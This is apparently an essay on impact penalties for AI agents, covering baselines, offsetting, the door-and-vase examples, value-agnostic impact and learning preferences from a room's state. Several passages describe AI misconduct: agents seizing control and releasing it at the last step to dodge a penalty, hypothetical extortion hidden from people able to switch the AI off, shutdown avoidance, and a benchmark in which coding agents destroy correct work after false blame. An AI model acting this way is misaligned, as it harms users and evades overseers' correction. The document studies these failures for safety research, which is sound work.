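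Whether the measure counts the loss of the vaccines depends on how the designer describes the states. If the description includes the vaccines' condition, every state with usable vaccines has become unreachable, and relative reachability counts the loss even without discounting. If it includes only whether the refrigerator is running, the robot has restored the original state and the measure counts no loss. Amodei and colleagues illustrated the same dependence on description with the spinning fan, but here the coarser description leaves out the damage.

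### Penalizing every step or only the end

How much a temporary effect counts also depends on when the penalty applies. Suppose an agent's distance from the baseline at four successive moments is 0, 4, 4 and 0. A penalty equal to the distance at every step totals 8. A penalty equal to the change in distance is 4 when the agent causes the disturbance, 0 while it lasts, and −4 when the agent reverses it, which cancels the earlier penalty and brings the total to 0.

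The cancellation works for any sequence. If d₀ is the distance at the start and d_T the distance at the end, the changes add up to

(d₁ − d₀) + (d₂ − d₁) + … + (d_T − d_{T−1}) = d_T − d₀

Every distance in between is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels out. An agent that starts at the baseline therefore has a total penalty of d_T, whatever it did on the way.

If the agent discounts later rewards, simple differences no longer cancel. With γ = 0.9, the agent would lose 4 on the first step and get back only 0.81 × 4 = 3.24 on the third. The penalty at each step has to be γ × (new distance) − (old distance). The discounted total is then

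γ^T × d_T − d₀

For the sequence 0, 4, 4, 0, the three discounted terms are 3.6, −0.36 and −3.24, which again add up to 0.

Griffin, Skalse and colleagues (2022), in *All's Well That Ends Well*, studied penalties of this kind, which they call distance-impact penalties. They proved that the size of the penalty depends only on the agent's final impact on the environment. They also proved exactly when a wrongly chosen penalty leaves the agent's best policy unchanged, and how far the policy can go wrong otherwise. In tests in various gridworlds, the penalties prevented side effects and still let the agents complete their tasks. The method works with model-free algorithms, which learn without a model that predicts the result of each action. This is a practical advantage over measures that have to simulate what would have happened if the agent had done nothing.

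Designers have long used rewards of this form to guide a reinforcement learning agent without changing what it should ultimately do. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* shows that a designer can reward the change in any function of the state from one step to the next without changing the best policies. An impact penalty with no influence on the best policy would be useless. The distance-impact penalty can influence it because of its last term, γ^T × d_T, which depends on the state in which the agent leaves the environment when the episode ends. If γ is below 1, γ^T shrinks as the episode gets longer. With γ = 0.9, lasting damage of 4 adds a penalty of 2.9 if the episode ends after 3 steps but only 0.5 if it ends after 20. In a task that never ends, γ^T shrinks towards zero and the penalty has no influence.

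A penalty at every step has a different fault. If the distances are 0, 4, 4, 4 and 0, the undiscounted total is 12. If the agent does permanent damage just before the end, so that the distances are 0, 0, 0, 0 and 4, the total is only 4. The penalty therefore favors breaking something permanently on the last step over blocking a doorway for three steps in the middle of the task.

The future-task reward that Krakovna and colleagues introduced in 2020 falls between these two rules. Before the current task ends, the reward is multiplied by 1 − γ, because they treat 1 − γ as the chance that the task ends at any given step. A temporary loss of options then counts in proportion to the chance that the next task begins while the loss lasts. The table applies all three rules to the same distances, with γ = 0.9 and later penalties discounted.

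| When the penalty applies | Temporary effect (0, 4, 4, 0) | Lasting effect (0, 4, 4, 4) |
|---|---|---|
| In full at every step | 6.84 | 9.76 |
| On changes in distance | 0 | 2.92 |
| In full at the end, one tenth before that | 0.68 | 3.60 |

The future-task rule suits the case of the chair, where a temporary move matters a little because someone might need the chair sooner than expected. None of the rules suits the case of the cold ward. The per-step rule gives the cold ward a large penalty, but it gives the chair the same penalty for the same distance and duration. Under a distance-impact penalty, the robot could leave the patients in the cold all night without being penalized, as long as the ward was warm again at the end.

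Under a distance-impact penalty, an agent could also take control of its surroundings, use that control to finish its task, and avoid the penalty by giving up control on the last step. A designer who relies on the penalty to prevent catastrophe would have to trust that the last step comes and that the agent gives up control. If the designer measures distance from the starting state, the agent again has a reason to interfere with changes that people make.

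### The door left open

Some effects of an action appear only later. If an agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase breaks only when it reaches the ground. The stepwise inaction baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing at that step, misses this effect because, by the time the vase breaks, it would break even if the agent did nothing.

Researchers address this with inaction rollouts. The agent simulates taking the action and then doing nothing, and also simulates doing nothing from the start. The vase breaks only in the first simulation, so the penalty applies when the agent lets go. Turner and colleagues compared the two simulations at a single later moment, which misses anything that happens afterward. Krakovna and colleagues compared them at every later moment, giving less weight to more distant ones. With γ = 0.99, a permanent loss that begins two steps later counts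 at 98% of its full size, and one that begins a hundred steps later counts at 37%.

Rollouts still don't handle every case, as Krakovna and colleagues showed in 2020 with an example of an agent leaving a house to go to a shop. The agent has to open the door to leave. If the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase inside. The agent can prevent this by closing the door behind it, which takes one more action.

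Suppose the trip is worth 10 points, each action subtracts 1, and λ is 3. The broken vase counts as a deviation of 1, and the penalty for it applies once. Leaving takes two actions, or three if the agent also closes the door.

| Baseline | Leave the door open | Close the door |
|---|---|---|
| Stepwise inaction, with rollouts | 10 − 2 − 3 = 5 | 10 − 3 − 3 = 4 |
| Inaction from the start | 10 − 2 − 3 = 5 | 10 − 3 = 7 |

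With the stepwise baseline, the agent incurs the penalty when it opens the door, because the rollout predicts a broken vase. Once the door is open, the baseline includes a broken vase, because the vase would break if the agent did nothing. Closing the door doesn't cancel the earlier penalty, and the agent loses a point for the extra action. Krakovna said on AXRP that this baseline would even penalize closing the door, since that changes the default outcome.

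A larger λ doesn't help, because it lowers both totals in the first row equally. Above λ = 8, the agent stays at home, although it could have gone to the shop and closed the door without harming anything.

The inaction baseline compares the outcome with a world in which the agent never opened the door. The vase is whole in that world, so the agent avoids the penalty by closing the door, and it does so whenever λ is greater than 1. This is a form of offsetting, and here the owner of the house would want it.

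Filan had earlier devised a similar test in which the agent builds a nuclear power plant that pollutes its surroundings, and should then clean up the pollution. Under the stepwise baseline, the pollution is part of the default once the plant is running, so the agent has no reason to remove it. The inaction baseline compares the outcome with a world in which nobody built the plant, so the agent has a reason to remove the pollution. But that world also lacks the plant's electricity, so an agent that has already collected its reward could lower its penalty further by shutting the plant down.

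### The vase on the conveyor belt

In 2019, Krakovna and colleagues tested for this kind of unwanted offsetting in the gridworld where a rescued vase breaks if the agent puts it back on the conveyor belt. The agent earns 50 points for the rescue, and each episode lasts 20 steps. An agent with no impact penalty left the vase off the belt nearly every time, with a score of 0.98 out of 1.

With the inaction baseline and discounting, agents using relative reachability put the vase back and scored 0. In the baseline world the vase has broken, so states with a broken vase are immediately reachable. If the vase is whole, the agent needs a few steps to reach those states, and with discounting this delay counts as a small loss of reachability at every step. The agent already has its reward, so even a small loss is enough to make it put the vase back.

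Relative reachability produced no offsetting when it was undiscounted and counted only losses of reachability. An agent with a whole vase can still break it at any time, so it has lost no options. When the penalty counted both gains and losses, the agent put the vase back even without discounting, because saving the vase had added options. With the stepwise baseline, no measure produced offsetting.

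Krakovna and colleagues concluded that a penalty meant to include reversible changes needs the stepwise baseline. A year later they recommended against that baseline because it lets the agent leave the door open. A designer who wants temporary effects to count therefore has to choose between an agent that leaves the door open and one that may put the vase back on the belt. Ignoring reversible changes avoids the vase problem in this gridworld, but the penalty then doesn't count temporary harms like the cold ward.

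Krakovna prefers to solve this by correcting the task reward. The agent put the vase back because it was rewarded for a single act of rescue. If it earned reward at every step while the vase was whole, it would lose future reward by breaking the vase, and the inaction baseline could still give it a reason to close doors. The one-time reward had also caused a problem in her first version of the gridworld, where the agent could repeatedly take the vase off the belt and put it back, earning the reward each time. She stopped this by changing the layout so that a vase put back on the belt always stayed out of the agent's reach. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* traces some well-known faults of this type to rewards that are not differences in the value of a function of the states. If the agent had lost as much reward for putting the vase back as it earned for taking it off, it would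 have gained nothing from repeating the cycle.

Filan doubted that designers could correct the reward in more important cases. If an AI system invents a cure for cancer, the purpose of the cure is to let people live longer and do what they want with the extra years. These consequences are absent from the baseline world, so an agent could lower its penalty by preventing them. To correct for this, a designer would have to include all the good consequences in the reward. That is as hard as listing all the bad ones, which the impact penalty was meant to make unnecessary.

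Krakovna agreed that this was difficult and had no satisfactory answer. She suggested resetting the baseline once the agent completes its task, so that later comparisons start from a world that contains the cure, but called the idea "a bit hacky." Resetting would protect the rescued vase and the cured patients. It would work for the power plant only if the agent had cleaned up before the reset. Any later pollution would be part of the new baseline, just as the broken vase was when the door was open. She thought a penalty might need information about human preferences to distinguish the pollution from the longer lives.

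Naiff and Goel consider a compromise in which the agent compares what would happen over a limited period if it acted now and then stopped, with what would happen if it stopped immediately. They say that within that period the comparison behaves like an inaction baseline that starts now, so offsetting can occur, and that the penalty does not cover effects that appear later. They think this may be a reasonable compromise, because short-term offsetting includes desirable actions such as closing the door, and undesirable short-term offsetting may do little damage.

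Offsetting, in which an agent undoes its own effects, can do more harm after a long delay because people come to rely on the change. If an agent builds a footbridge and removes it five years later, the riverbank looks as it did before, but families who moved to the far side can no longer reach the school. Removing the bridge after an hour would have harmed nobody. A measure that uses the original riverbank as its baseline rewards the removal in both cases, even though the later removal causes harm.

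### Is it enough that people can recover?

Turner argued, in the discussion under his 2018 list of desirable properties, that an impact measure has succeeded if people can recover from the bad things an agent does. A commenter had asked how a measure without knowledge of human values could permit an AI that beats people at games. Turner thought that losing at games, unlike a catastrophe, leaves people able to achieve their other goals.

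Another commenter objected that people might have the goal of never causing extreme suffering, including in a computer simulation. Nobody could recover from failing at this goal, because the suffering would still have occurred.

Turner conceded that impact measures, including AUP, do nothing to prevent suffering inside an AI system's own computations. The existing formal models don't treat the agent's reasoning as part of the environment, and he considered this a separate problem. But he thought people want as little extreme suffering as possible, and he doubted that their goal is for it never to happen. If it were, learning of a single past instance would mean that the universe was partly ruined for them forever, which didn't sound right to him.

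The commenter replied that designers, or humanity as a whole, might want to avoid being responsible for extreme suffering, which is different from wanting it never to have happened. The commenter added that a superintelligent AI could probably cause much worse suffering than anything in history, so people could still lose a great deal even if they had already failed at the strict version of the goal.

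Turner's argument is persuasive against a goal that a single failure ruins forever, but it doesn't justify ignoring temporary harm. If people want as little suffering as possible, each additional hour of it makes things worse, even if everyone affected later regains every ability they had. The recoverability test is therefore reasonable for a penalty that only has to keep disasters from becoming permanent, but too weak for one meant to prevent side effects in general.

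The two also disagreed about whether AUP would prevent such harm in practice. The commenter worried that an AI might deliberately cause suffering to extort people, which might require little physical activity and could be the lowest-impact way to reach its goal. Turner expected AUP to discourage this, because the penalty would rise if extortion increased the agent's power or if its actions made people more likely to switch it off. The commenter answered that the AI could threaten a different group and force them to keep the threat secret from anyone able to switch it off. Turner generally doubted that an AUP agent would choose such a plan, but didn't claim that it never would. He regarded protection against temporary harm as a bonus. The commenter thought it should be a primary purpose of an impact measure, since temporary harms are negative side effects too.

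The commenter who had raised the question about games pointed out that people can buy a new vase. Turner replied that breaking a replaceable vase still has an impact under AUP, though a smaller one, and that a slight penalty is enough to make the agent avoid it when the task doesn't require breaking it. AUP therefore counts recoverable changes, even though Turner judged a measure by whether people could recover.

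### Blocking irreversible actions

Some safeguards for language-model agents apply a version of the recoverability test to individual tool calls. In *You're Right, Let Me Fix It*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested one such safeguard on agents that are falsely blamed for later problems. In each of their 365 tasks, the agent either completes some work correctly or takes over correct work from an earlier session, and is then falsely told that the work has caused a fault. The agent cannot access the facts that would settle the matter, so it should leave the work alone and ask for evidence.

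In one task, an infrastructure leader blames an approved security certificate setting for a fault on a website. GPT-5.6 Sol removed the setting even though it recognized that it had no replacement certificate and that the removal would disable secure connections. Of the 14 models Mao and colleagues ran in the coding tool Claude Code, the worst damaged correct work in 60% of runs and the best in 12.5%. Such damage is a harmful form of offsetting, in which an agent tries to repair an effect its work never had.

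Mao and colleagues then tried three interventions on two of the models, GPT-5.6 Sol and MiniMax-M3, in four different coding tools. An evidence rule told the agent to present new evidence it could check in its files before it reversed or deleted finished work. A gate on irreversible actions blocked such changes until the agent cited such evidence or a user confirmed the request a second time. The third intervention applied the same gate only when the recent record showed signs that the agent was accepting false blame or overlooking evidence. Severity in the table runs from 0 to 100.

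| Intervention | Runs with damage to correct work | Severity of damage | Severity of false confessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.9% | 34.4 | 37.6 |
| Evidence rule | 13.2% | 11.4 | 16.3 |
| Gate on irreversible actions | 11.9% | 9.6 | 21.6 |
| Gate activated by warning signs | 10.8% | 8.9 | 17.1 |

The gate on irreversible actions reduced the share of runs with damage by about 72%, slightly more than the evidence rule did, but it left more false confessions. A false confession counts as reversible because it deletes nothing and the agent can retract it. But a manager who believes it may blame the wrong team or stop looking for the real fault.

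These results probably overstate how well all three interventions work, because every accusation in the benchmark is false. An agent that refused to change anything would get a perfect score on damage. Mao and colleagues note that the design could also include justified accusations, which would show how often a gate blocks a repair that people need.

The benchmark also measures damage only from the final state, as a distance-impact penalty does. In the certificate task, a program attempts 60 secure connections after the agent has finished and counts how many fail. If the agent removed the setting and restored it an hour later, all 60 would succeed, even though visitors could not connect securely during that hour.

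## Whether impact can be defined without human values

The certificate test relies on its designers already knowing that a website needs secure connections. A value-agnostic impact measure has to detect damage without such knowledge. Researchers disagree about whether any formula can do this and still be useful.

The main reason to try to define impact without human values is that an impact penalty should still work when an AI system has learned the wrong values. Suppose designers have a 90% chance of giving the system the right values, and the penalty has a 90% chance of stopping the system if they don't. If the two failures are independent, both happen in 1 case out of 100. If the penalty relies on the same learned values, it fails whenever they are wrong, and nothing stops the system in 10 cases out of 100. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why Turner wanted a value-agnostic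 measure. He added that a measure based on a model of human preferences is at least as inaccurate as that model.

Turner also argued that a fully reliable value-laden measure would be too hard to build. If a measure always indicated how much worse an action made things for people, a designer could reverse its sign and have the agent maximize the result. The agent would then have the right values and wouldn't need a penalty. But this argument applies only to a measure that covers everything people care about, and most researchers who want some human input want much less than that.

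### Value impact and objective impact

Turner hopes for a value-agnostic measure because he thinks some events matter to almost any agent. Other events matter only to agents with particular values, and he calls this value impact. To illustrate it, he imagines XYZ, a robot from a planet whose inhabitants value only collections of pebbles. If all the pebbles turned into obsidian, XYZ would lose everything it cares about, while a human visitor would hardly mind. Humans also care when people are suffering on a distant planet, but XYZ doesn't.

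An asteroid that strikes the Earth is a disaster for everyone there, including XYZ, which can't collect pebbles once destroyed. Turner calls this objective impact, meaning that it doesn't depend on an agent's goals, though it does depend on where the agent is. XYZ would lose nothing if it were at home when the asteroid struck. Many events have both kinds of impact. A promotion, for example, brings more money, which helps with nearly any goal, and a position that the person may value for its own sake.

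When a reader asked where to draw the line, Turner replied that natural events tend to affect either very few possible agents or nearly all of them, so an exact line is seldom necessary. Another reader gave an example that is harder to classify. Getting into a doctoral program at Berkeley had mattered a great deal to him, mainly because he could study AI alignment and live near his friends. He compared his admission to a gift voucher that only he could spend, and only at one chain of shops.

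Much of what people lose through side effects is like the voucher. A fire that destroys a family's photographs barely reduces their ability to pursue most goals, but they may mind it more than losing a month's pay. A measure of objective impact is therefore much better suited to preventing catastrophe than to preventing side effects of every size.

### Checking that an optimizer favors no objective

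In *Impact measurement and value-neutrality verification*, Hubinger uses a similar idea for a different purpose. He imagines dividing an AI model into a procedure that searches for good plans and an objective that determines which plans count as good. Designers could then separately check whether the objective is acceptable and whether the procedure is neutral between objectives.

A biased procedure could cause harm even when it does what its users want. Suppose two groups each have 100 units of resources. One wants something easy to measure, such as sales, and the other wants something hard to measure, such as wise government. If the procedure triples the first group's resources and multiplies the second group's by only 1.5, the first group's share rises from 50% to 67%. Over time, most resources would go toward goals that are easy to specify, even though nobody chose that outcome.

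Hubinger's check uses the standard deviation of the changes across objectives. At first he took the absolute values of the changes, as AUP does, and Turner pointed out the mistake. If a procedure raises one objective by 3 and lowers another by 3, the absolute changes are both 3, so their standard deviation is 0. The standard deviation of the signed changes is 3, which correctly reflects that the procedure helps one objective at the other's expense.

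The check still needs a set of objectives, and the result depends on which ones are in it. If a procedure adds 3 to each of three objectives, the standard deviation is 0. If the set also includes building perpetual motion machines, which no procedure can help with, the changes are 3, 3, 3 and 0, and the standard deviation rises to 1.3. A commenter who raised this problem thought rescaling might fix it but wasn't sure how. Hubinger wanted later work to remove the need for a set containing everything people value. His check needs a reasonable list of objectives, but nobody has to know which of them people actually hold, so it needs less information than value learning.

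Hubinger suggested that objective impact could mean a change in which values control the world's resources. Turner objected that avoiding shutdown helps an agent with almost every goal, so the standard deviation of the changes across goals would be small. Hubinger explained that he had been thinking of all the agents in the world, not the different goals one agent might have. An AI system that escapes shutdown gains resources that people lose, and the difference between its gain and their loss is large.

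### Air molecules and heat

When Turner asked other researchers for reasons to doubt impact measures, Krakovna's greatest concern was irrelevant factors. Any real action gives off heat and moves an enormous number of molecules, and people don't care where those molecules end up. A value-agnostic measure could easily count these changes as a larger impact than a broken vase. Filan shared this concern and couldn't see how a measure would work without a description of the world very close to the one people use to judge it.

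In one of Filan's test cases, a system has to cool a data center. It can run the cooling equipment normally, do nothing, or start an ice age. Because the atmosphere is chaotic, even normal cooling eventually changes the position of almost every air molecule, just as an ice age would. A measure based on the positions of molecules therefore penalizes both plans equally. Filan suggests using the average motion of the air in each region, which an ice age would change far more than normal cooling would.

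Someone has to choose which averages to use. Donald Hobson, a commenter on one of Armstrong's posts, proposed choosing quantities that remain useful for predicting something later. For example, the total mass of sand in a shaken box is still useful after a minute, while a scrambled code calculated from the exact position of one grain becomes useless almost at once. This rule doesn't mention human values, but Hobson called it a rough sketch and wouldn't have been surprised if no method of this kind worked.

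Krakovna considered limiting what the agent can perceive. If it can't detect individual molecules, two rooms that differ only at the molecular level look the same to it, as they do to people. But people can't see some poisonous gases, so designers might not want to limit an agent to human senses.

Turner answered that the problem doesn't arise for AUP, because AUP never compares states of the world. In his proposal for real environments, the auxiliary goals score sequences of the agent's observations. Krakovna doubted that this was enough when the goals are random, because she expected most random goals to reward particular arrangements of air molecules.

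A small calculation shows when she is right. Suppose an agent can keep a vase or break it, and the air around it has 100 equally likely arrangements that the agent can't control. Each random goal gives every combination of vase and air a score between 0 and 1. While the vase is intact, the agent can either keep it or break it, depending on which has the higher average score over the 100 arrangements. Both averages are close to 0.5, so the agent loses very little when the vase breaks. But if it learned to control the air, it could choose the best of 200 combinations.

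| What the random goals score | Average loss from breaking the vase | Average gain from controlling the air |
|---|---|---|
| The vase only | 0.167 | 0 |
| The vase and the air | 0.016 | 0.479 |

When the goals include the air, control over it counts about 29 times as much as the vase, although nobody wants the air in any particular arrangement. Raising λ increases both penalties but leaves their ratio unchanged. Turner's reply works if the observations leave out the air, as in the first row, but then whoever chooses the agent's sensors decides what can count as impact. Another commenter on Armstrong's post observed that making some preferences impossible to express is partly a choice between preferences.

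Observations can also leave out something that matters. One critic imagined an auxiliary goal of beating a friend, Rohin, at online Go. The agent permanently replaces Rohin with a simple program, while the screen still shows his name. The agent can no longer beat Rohin, but a goal scored only on what appears on the screen is as achievable as before. Turner answered that this goal never depended on who the opponent was, and that the loss would show up with a goal that required checking. He is right about the formula, but a designer would add the check only after realizing that the opponent's identity matters.

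Turner also asked Krakovna about using the agent's own survival as the only auxiliary goal. She agreed that her objection to random goals didn't apply to it. This measure needs no information about human values and directly concerns agents that resist shutdown. But it does little to protect the vase, because breaking a vase rarely affects whether the agent survives.

Turner thought that AUP might still respond to human values indirectly, because people can switch off an agent whose behavior they dislike, and the agent would then be less able to achieve its auxiliary goals. Shah replied that the more AUP relies on people's approval, the less value-agnostic it is.

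### Small acts with large consequences

Krakovna's next concern was butterfly effects, in which a minor action has large and unpredictable consequences. If someone takes a different route to work, people along the way may meet at different times, and eventually different children may be born. If all such consequences count, no action has a low impact.

People usually hold each other responsible only for effects that they could easily have predicted. An impact measure can do something similar by comparing the probability of an outcome with and without an action. Suppose a coastal city has a 1% chance of a hurricane this year. Running a cooling system will change the weather, but as far as anyone can tell, the chance remains 1%, so the predicted impact is zero. If an AI system worked out how to steer a hurricane into the city, the chance would rise to nearly 100%, and the measure would register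 a very large change.

Filan asked Krakovna on AXRP how a measure could ignore a butterfly's wings but count a deliberate hurricane. Comparing probabilities separates these two cases without any information about human values, but it doesn't separate a deliberate hurricane attack on a city from a rescue. If a hurricane were certain to hit the city and the system steered it out to sea, the probability of a hit would change by about as much as in the attack.

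Hobson proposed another value-agnostic rule, that an agent should not knowingly affect large amounts of energy. It could shuffle cards or ignore its effects on the weather, but if it discovered how to cause a hurricane by twitching its elbow, it would have to avoid that movement. The rule also forbids setting off nuclear weapons. But an agent can cause serious losses with very little energy, for example by deleting the only copy of somebody's research.

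Krakovna worried that exempting unpredictable effects might let an agent avoid the penalty by deliberately acting through butterfly effects. The easiest solution she saw was to restrict the agent's ability to model the consequences of its actions, which would also make the agent less useful.

She was less worried about chaos, which makes every action literally irreversible. Even if each action leads to a completely different future, the goal of having vases is harder to achieve in any future where the vase is broken. An agent can therefore preserve options even though it can't preserve states. She expected this to solve the problem only if designers could find a good set of goals that wasn't dominated by irrelevant details.

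It's also unclear how much a predictable effect should count when many trivial events could have caused it. In Filan's version of Armstrong and Levinstein's capricious voter example, Charlie would eat apricots and vote for Alice if the system weren't there. Charlie would enjoy biscuits more, but would then vote for Bob, and this one vote decides the election. Armstrong and Levinstein would let the system serve the biscuits. Filan was less sure, because a system allowed to influence many close decisions could greatly influence the world.

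He also described a variant that Armstrong had suggested. The system can make an ordinary breakfast, after which Charlie votes for Norman, or a uniquely delicious one that no other cook could make, after which Charlie votes for Meg. Filan's instinct was to serve the ordinary breakfast. He took this as a reason to serve apricots in the first case, which is also what existing impact penalties would typically lead the system to do. These judgments depend on how much people value keeping machines from deciding elections, even though they don't depend on who would govern better.

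### The bucket of water

*Reversible changes* (Armstrong, 2019) gives an example in which the physical event is the same each time and only its importance to people varies. A robot has to cross a shallow pool with a bucket of water at its edge. The fastest route is to run straight through, kicking the bucket into the pool. The bucket's water has a slightly different balance of salts from the pool's.

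If people care only about having a bucket of water, the robot can refill it from the pool. If a factory needs the water's exact balance of salts, restoring that balance takes a lot of work. If the water comes from the last bath someone's husband took before he died, nobody can replace it.

Suppose a value-agnostic measure assigns every spill a deviation of 0.5, and kicking a bucket saves the robot 2 points. The robot kicks every bucket if λ is below 4 and walks around every bucket if λ is above 4, so no value of λ makes it kick the ordinary water but leave the bathwater alone.

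Turner replied that the robot could walk around the bucket, since kicking it would change the robot's ability to achieve most goals and avoiding it carried no real risk. He also thought the example missed the purpose of AUP, which is to stop an agent from taking power away from people. Armstrong answered that some tasks require the robot to kick the bucket or do something equivalent. Almost any action causes a permanent loss according to some possible goal, so an agent that avoided all such losses would never act. Turner's reply is adequate if the penalty only has to prevent catastrophe, because spilling bathwater is not a catastrophe by his definition. It doesn't help a designer who wants to prevent smaller side effects.

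Other commenters looked for physical differences between the buckets. One suggested that AUP would assign a larger penalty when the salt mixture was expensive to replace, because an agent pursuing almost any goal that needed the mixture would have to pay for a new one. Hobson pointed out that if the water were going into a nuclear reactor, the wrong balance of salts might cause an explosion, and a measure could detect the explosion without using the fact that people dislike explosions. These replies address industrial water but not the bathwater, which has no market price and no large physical consequences.

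Krakovna separated the value of the task from the value of the water. If the robot is running to put out a fire across the pool, the designer can choose a small λ so that the robot kicks the bucket. Adjusting λ distinguishes a fire from an ordinary errand, but on the same errand the robot still treats every bucket alike. To distinguish between buckets, she proposed giving more weight to the states or goals that matter to people.

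Armstrong concluded that a measure of low impact needs some human preferences but not all of them. People with very different values can agree about what counts as low impact, so the measure needs only the values they share. His example supports the claim that some preferences are needed better than the claim that shared values are enough. Most people would agree to spare the bathwater once they knew where it came from, but the robot would have to learn that fact about one particular household.

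### Krakovna's position

On AXRP, Krakovna said an impact measure probably can't be both value-agnostic and useful, a point she credited to Shah. She wasn't sure how much she liked the bucket example, but she accepted the general conclusion. She also thought this limitation mattered less than people supposed, since a measure can contain information about human preferences as long as it needs less than an AI system would need to learn human values in general.

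Turner was more optimistic. He suspected, with low confidence, that designers could have any two of three things: an agent capable of large effects, freedom from a fixed description of the world, and almost no assumptions about human values. He also warned against concluding too quickly that a problem requires human values. A different framing might let designers describe an agent that does only small things without listing everything bad it shouldn't do, even though such a list seems necessary. The bucket example does show that a measure can't determine whose feelings are at stake from identical physical facts, but Turner's warning is a fair reason not to treat it as a proof that defining impact requires human values.

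Designers can include preferences in a measure through the way they describe states. Kovalenko and Redchych did this when they labelled sending an email as destructive, although the sender could withdraw it with a second email. Krakovna wanted descriptions to be as detailed as people's real preferences require, but a designer can't know whether a description is detailed enough without information about those preferences.

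Designers can also put preferences into the weights on states or auxiliary goals. Suppose spilling the bucket makes 2 out of 10 states unreachable. With equal weights, the average loss of reachability is 0.2. If those two states each have a weight of 16 and the others each have a weight of 1, the average is 32/40, or 0.8. If the two states have a weight of 0, the spill doesn't count. With AUP, designers could choose auxiliary goals that cover a broad sample of what people care about and hope that protecting these also protects the rest. Krakovna thought this might be difficult but was unlikely to be as hard as learning human values in general.

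The remaining possibility is for the agent to infer people's preferences from how they have already arranged the world. Krakovna regarded this as the best existing evidence for her position, because the agent learns something close to an impact measure without asking anyone anything.

### Learning from a room that people have arranged

*Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) starts from the fact that people have usually been acting in a place before a robot arrives. If a fragile vase is still intact after months in a busy room, the people there have probably been avoiding it. A penalty that uses doing nothing as its baseline relies on the same fact but discourages every change, whereas a robot that infers the reasons for the arrangement can make the changes people would welcome.

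The method, Reward Learning by Simulating the Past, needs a list of features, such as the number of broken vases, and a model of how actions change the room. It assumes that a person, Alice, has been acting there for a certain number of steps and usually chooses well. For each possible set of weights on the features, it calculates how likely Alice's actions would have been to leave the room as it is now. It then looks for the weights that make this outcome most likely.

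In a simplified case, suppose Alice crossed the room once before the robot arrived. The route through the vase takes four steps and the route around it takes six, and each step subtracts 1 point from her total. The robot considers only two possibilities, that a broken vase doesn't bother her at all or that it bothers her as much as losing 4 points. It assumes that the probability of her taking each route is proportional to e raised to her point total for that route.

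| | Alice doesn't mind | Alice minds |
|---|---|---|
| Points for going through the vase | −4 | −8 |
| Points for going around | −6 | −6 |
| Probability of going around | 12% | 88% |

Suppose the robot initially assigns a 20% probability to Alice minding. The expected loss from breaking the vase is then 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 points. Going through the vase saves 2 points, so the robot would break it. But the vase is 7.4 times as likely to be intact if Alice minds as if she doesn't. Once the robot takes this into account, the probability rises to 65% and the expected loss to 2.6 points, so the robot goes around.

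If the vase had stood in a corner that Alice had no reason to visit, it would have survived whether or not she cared about it. The probability would have stayed at 20%, and the robot would have broken the vase if its own route went through that corner.

Shah and colleagues tested the full method in small simulated rooms. They added the inferred reward to a task reward that left out something Alice wanted, and compared this combined reward with two impact penalties and with the task reward alone. One penalty measured the distance from the starting features, and the other was undiscounted relative reachability with an inaction baseline. They tuned the balance between the task reward and the added term for every method that had one.

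| Test | Task reward alone | Distance from start | Relative reachability | Inferred preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid a vase | fail | pass | pass | pass |
| Avoid a moving toy train | fail | fail | pass | pass |
| Pick apples without being told to | fail | fail | fail | pass |
| Keep the train running, with a reward for it | pass | only with a small penalty | only with a small penalty | pass |
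| Keep the train running, with no reward for it | fail | fail | fail | pass |
| Avoid a vase far from Alice's route | fail | pass | pass | fail |

The agent with the distance penalty broke the toy train immediately, because a broken train stays in one place. In the tests where the train needed a new battery, both penalties counted using a battery as an unwanted change. With the method that inferred preferences, the robot delivered the remaining battery. One of the two batteries was already gone and the train was still running, which indicated that Alice wanted it to run.

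The last test confirms the weakness in the simplified case. The researchers told the robot where Alice had started, and none of her reasonable routes from there passed the vase. The robot therefore learned almost nothing about whether she wanted the vase intact, and it broke the vase. When they told it only that she could have started anywhere, it considered routes on which she might have broken the vase, and it left the vase alone.

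The method also has to assume how long Alice has been acting. If the assumed time is too short, the room provides little evidence about what she wants. If it is too long, the robot still learns what to avoid, because a vase that has stayed intact for longer is stronger evidence that she avoids breaking it. But the robot may misjudge what she wants done. If it assumes she has acted for a hundred steps and sees only two apples in a basket, it may conclude that she doesn't care much about apples, since she had time to pick many more.

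Shah and colleagues also pointed out that people depend on some conditions they did nothing to create. The atmosphere contains oxygen in spite of human activity, so the method wouldn't infer that people want to breathe. They considered this a minor problem for household robots, but thought it might become important for more capable AI systems. It is a serious gap if the penalty is meant to prevent catastrophe.

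*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) places this method in a general theory of how robots learn from people. The theory treats many kinds of feedback, including explicit rewards and punishments, as choices from a set of options. Under this theory, a robot can interpret the starting state directly as the person's choice from all possible starting states. Each state stands for all the sequences of human actions that could have led to it. This interpretation is simpler, but if the set includes states that Alice could never have brought about, the robot may treat things she had no control over as things she chose.

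Krakovna's description of the method as needing no human input is accurate only after someone has set it up. In the experiments, the researchers gave the robot a complete model of the room and included "number of broken vases" as a feature. They had already decided that broken vases were worth counting, so the robot only had to learn how much they matter. Shah and colleagues acknowledged that these assumptions were unrealistic and thought later work could relax them.

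### Whether the penalty still has a job

A penalty that needs human preferences may be redundant. Filan suspected that once people had supplied a good enough description of the world, designers could use it to teach the AI system human values directly and drop the penalty. Hubinger argued similarly in *Impact measurement and value-neutrality verification* that an impact measure would have to capture nearly everything people care about to fully correct a badly chosen training objective, and he couldn't see what it would then add.

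On AXRP, Krakovna tentatively suggested that a separate penalty might make the reward easier for people to interpret. If one part of the reward describes the task and another describes what to leave alone, designers can inspect the second part by itself. The toy train experiment provides some support. The inferred weights implied that Alice disliked batteries, because the method could hardly distinguish a wish to use up batteries from a wish to keep the train running. The researchers could see this because each weight belonged to a named feature. In a large neural network, separating the penalty from the task wouldn't by itself make either part readable.

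That method doesn't entirely separate the two parts either. The inferred reward includes both the task Alice was doing and the things she was avoiding, so the robot may do her old task instead of its new one. Shah and colleagues suggest dividing the inferred reward into her tasks and the background conditions she wanted to preserve. If several people had used the room for different purposes, whatever they all avoided would probably belong to the background.

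Another researcher who answered Turner's question suggested basing a penalty on people's judgments of how different two situations are, instead of which one is better. Two people who disagree about whether a wall should be blue or yellow may still agree that repainting it is a small change and that demolishing it is a large one. A measure trained on such answers would still rely on human judgment, but people wouldn't have to agree on which outcome is better. The researcher doubted that this approach would remove the main difficulties of teaching an AI human values.

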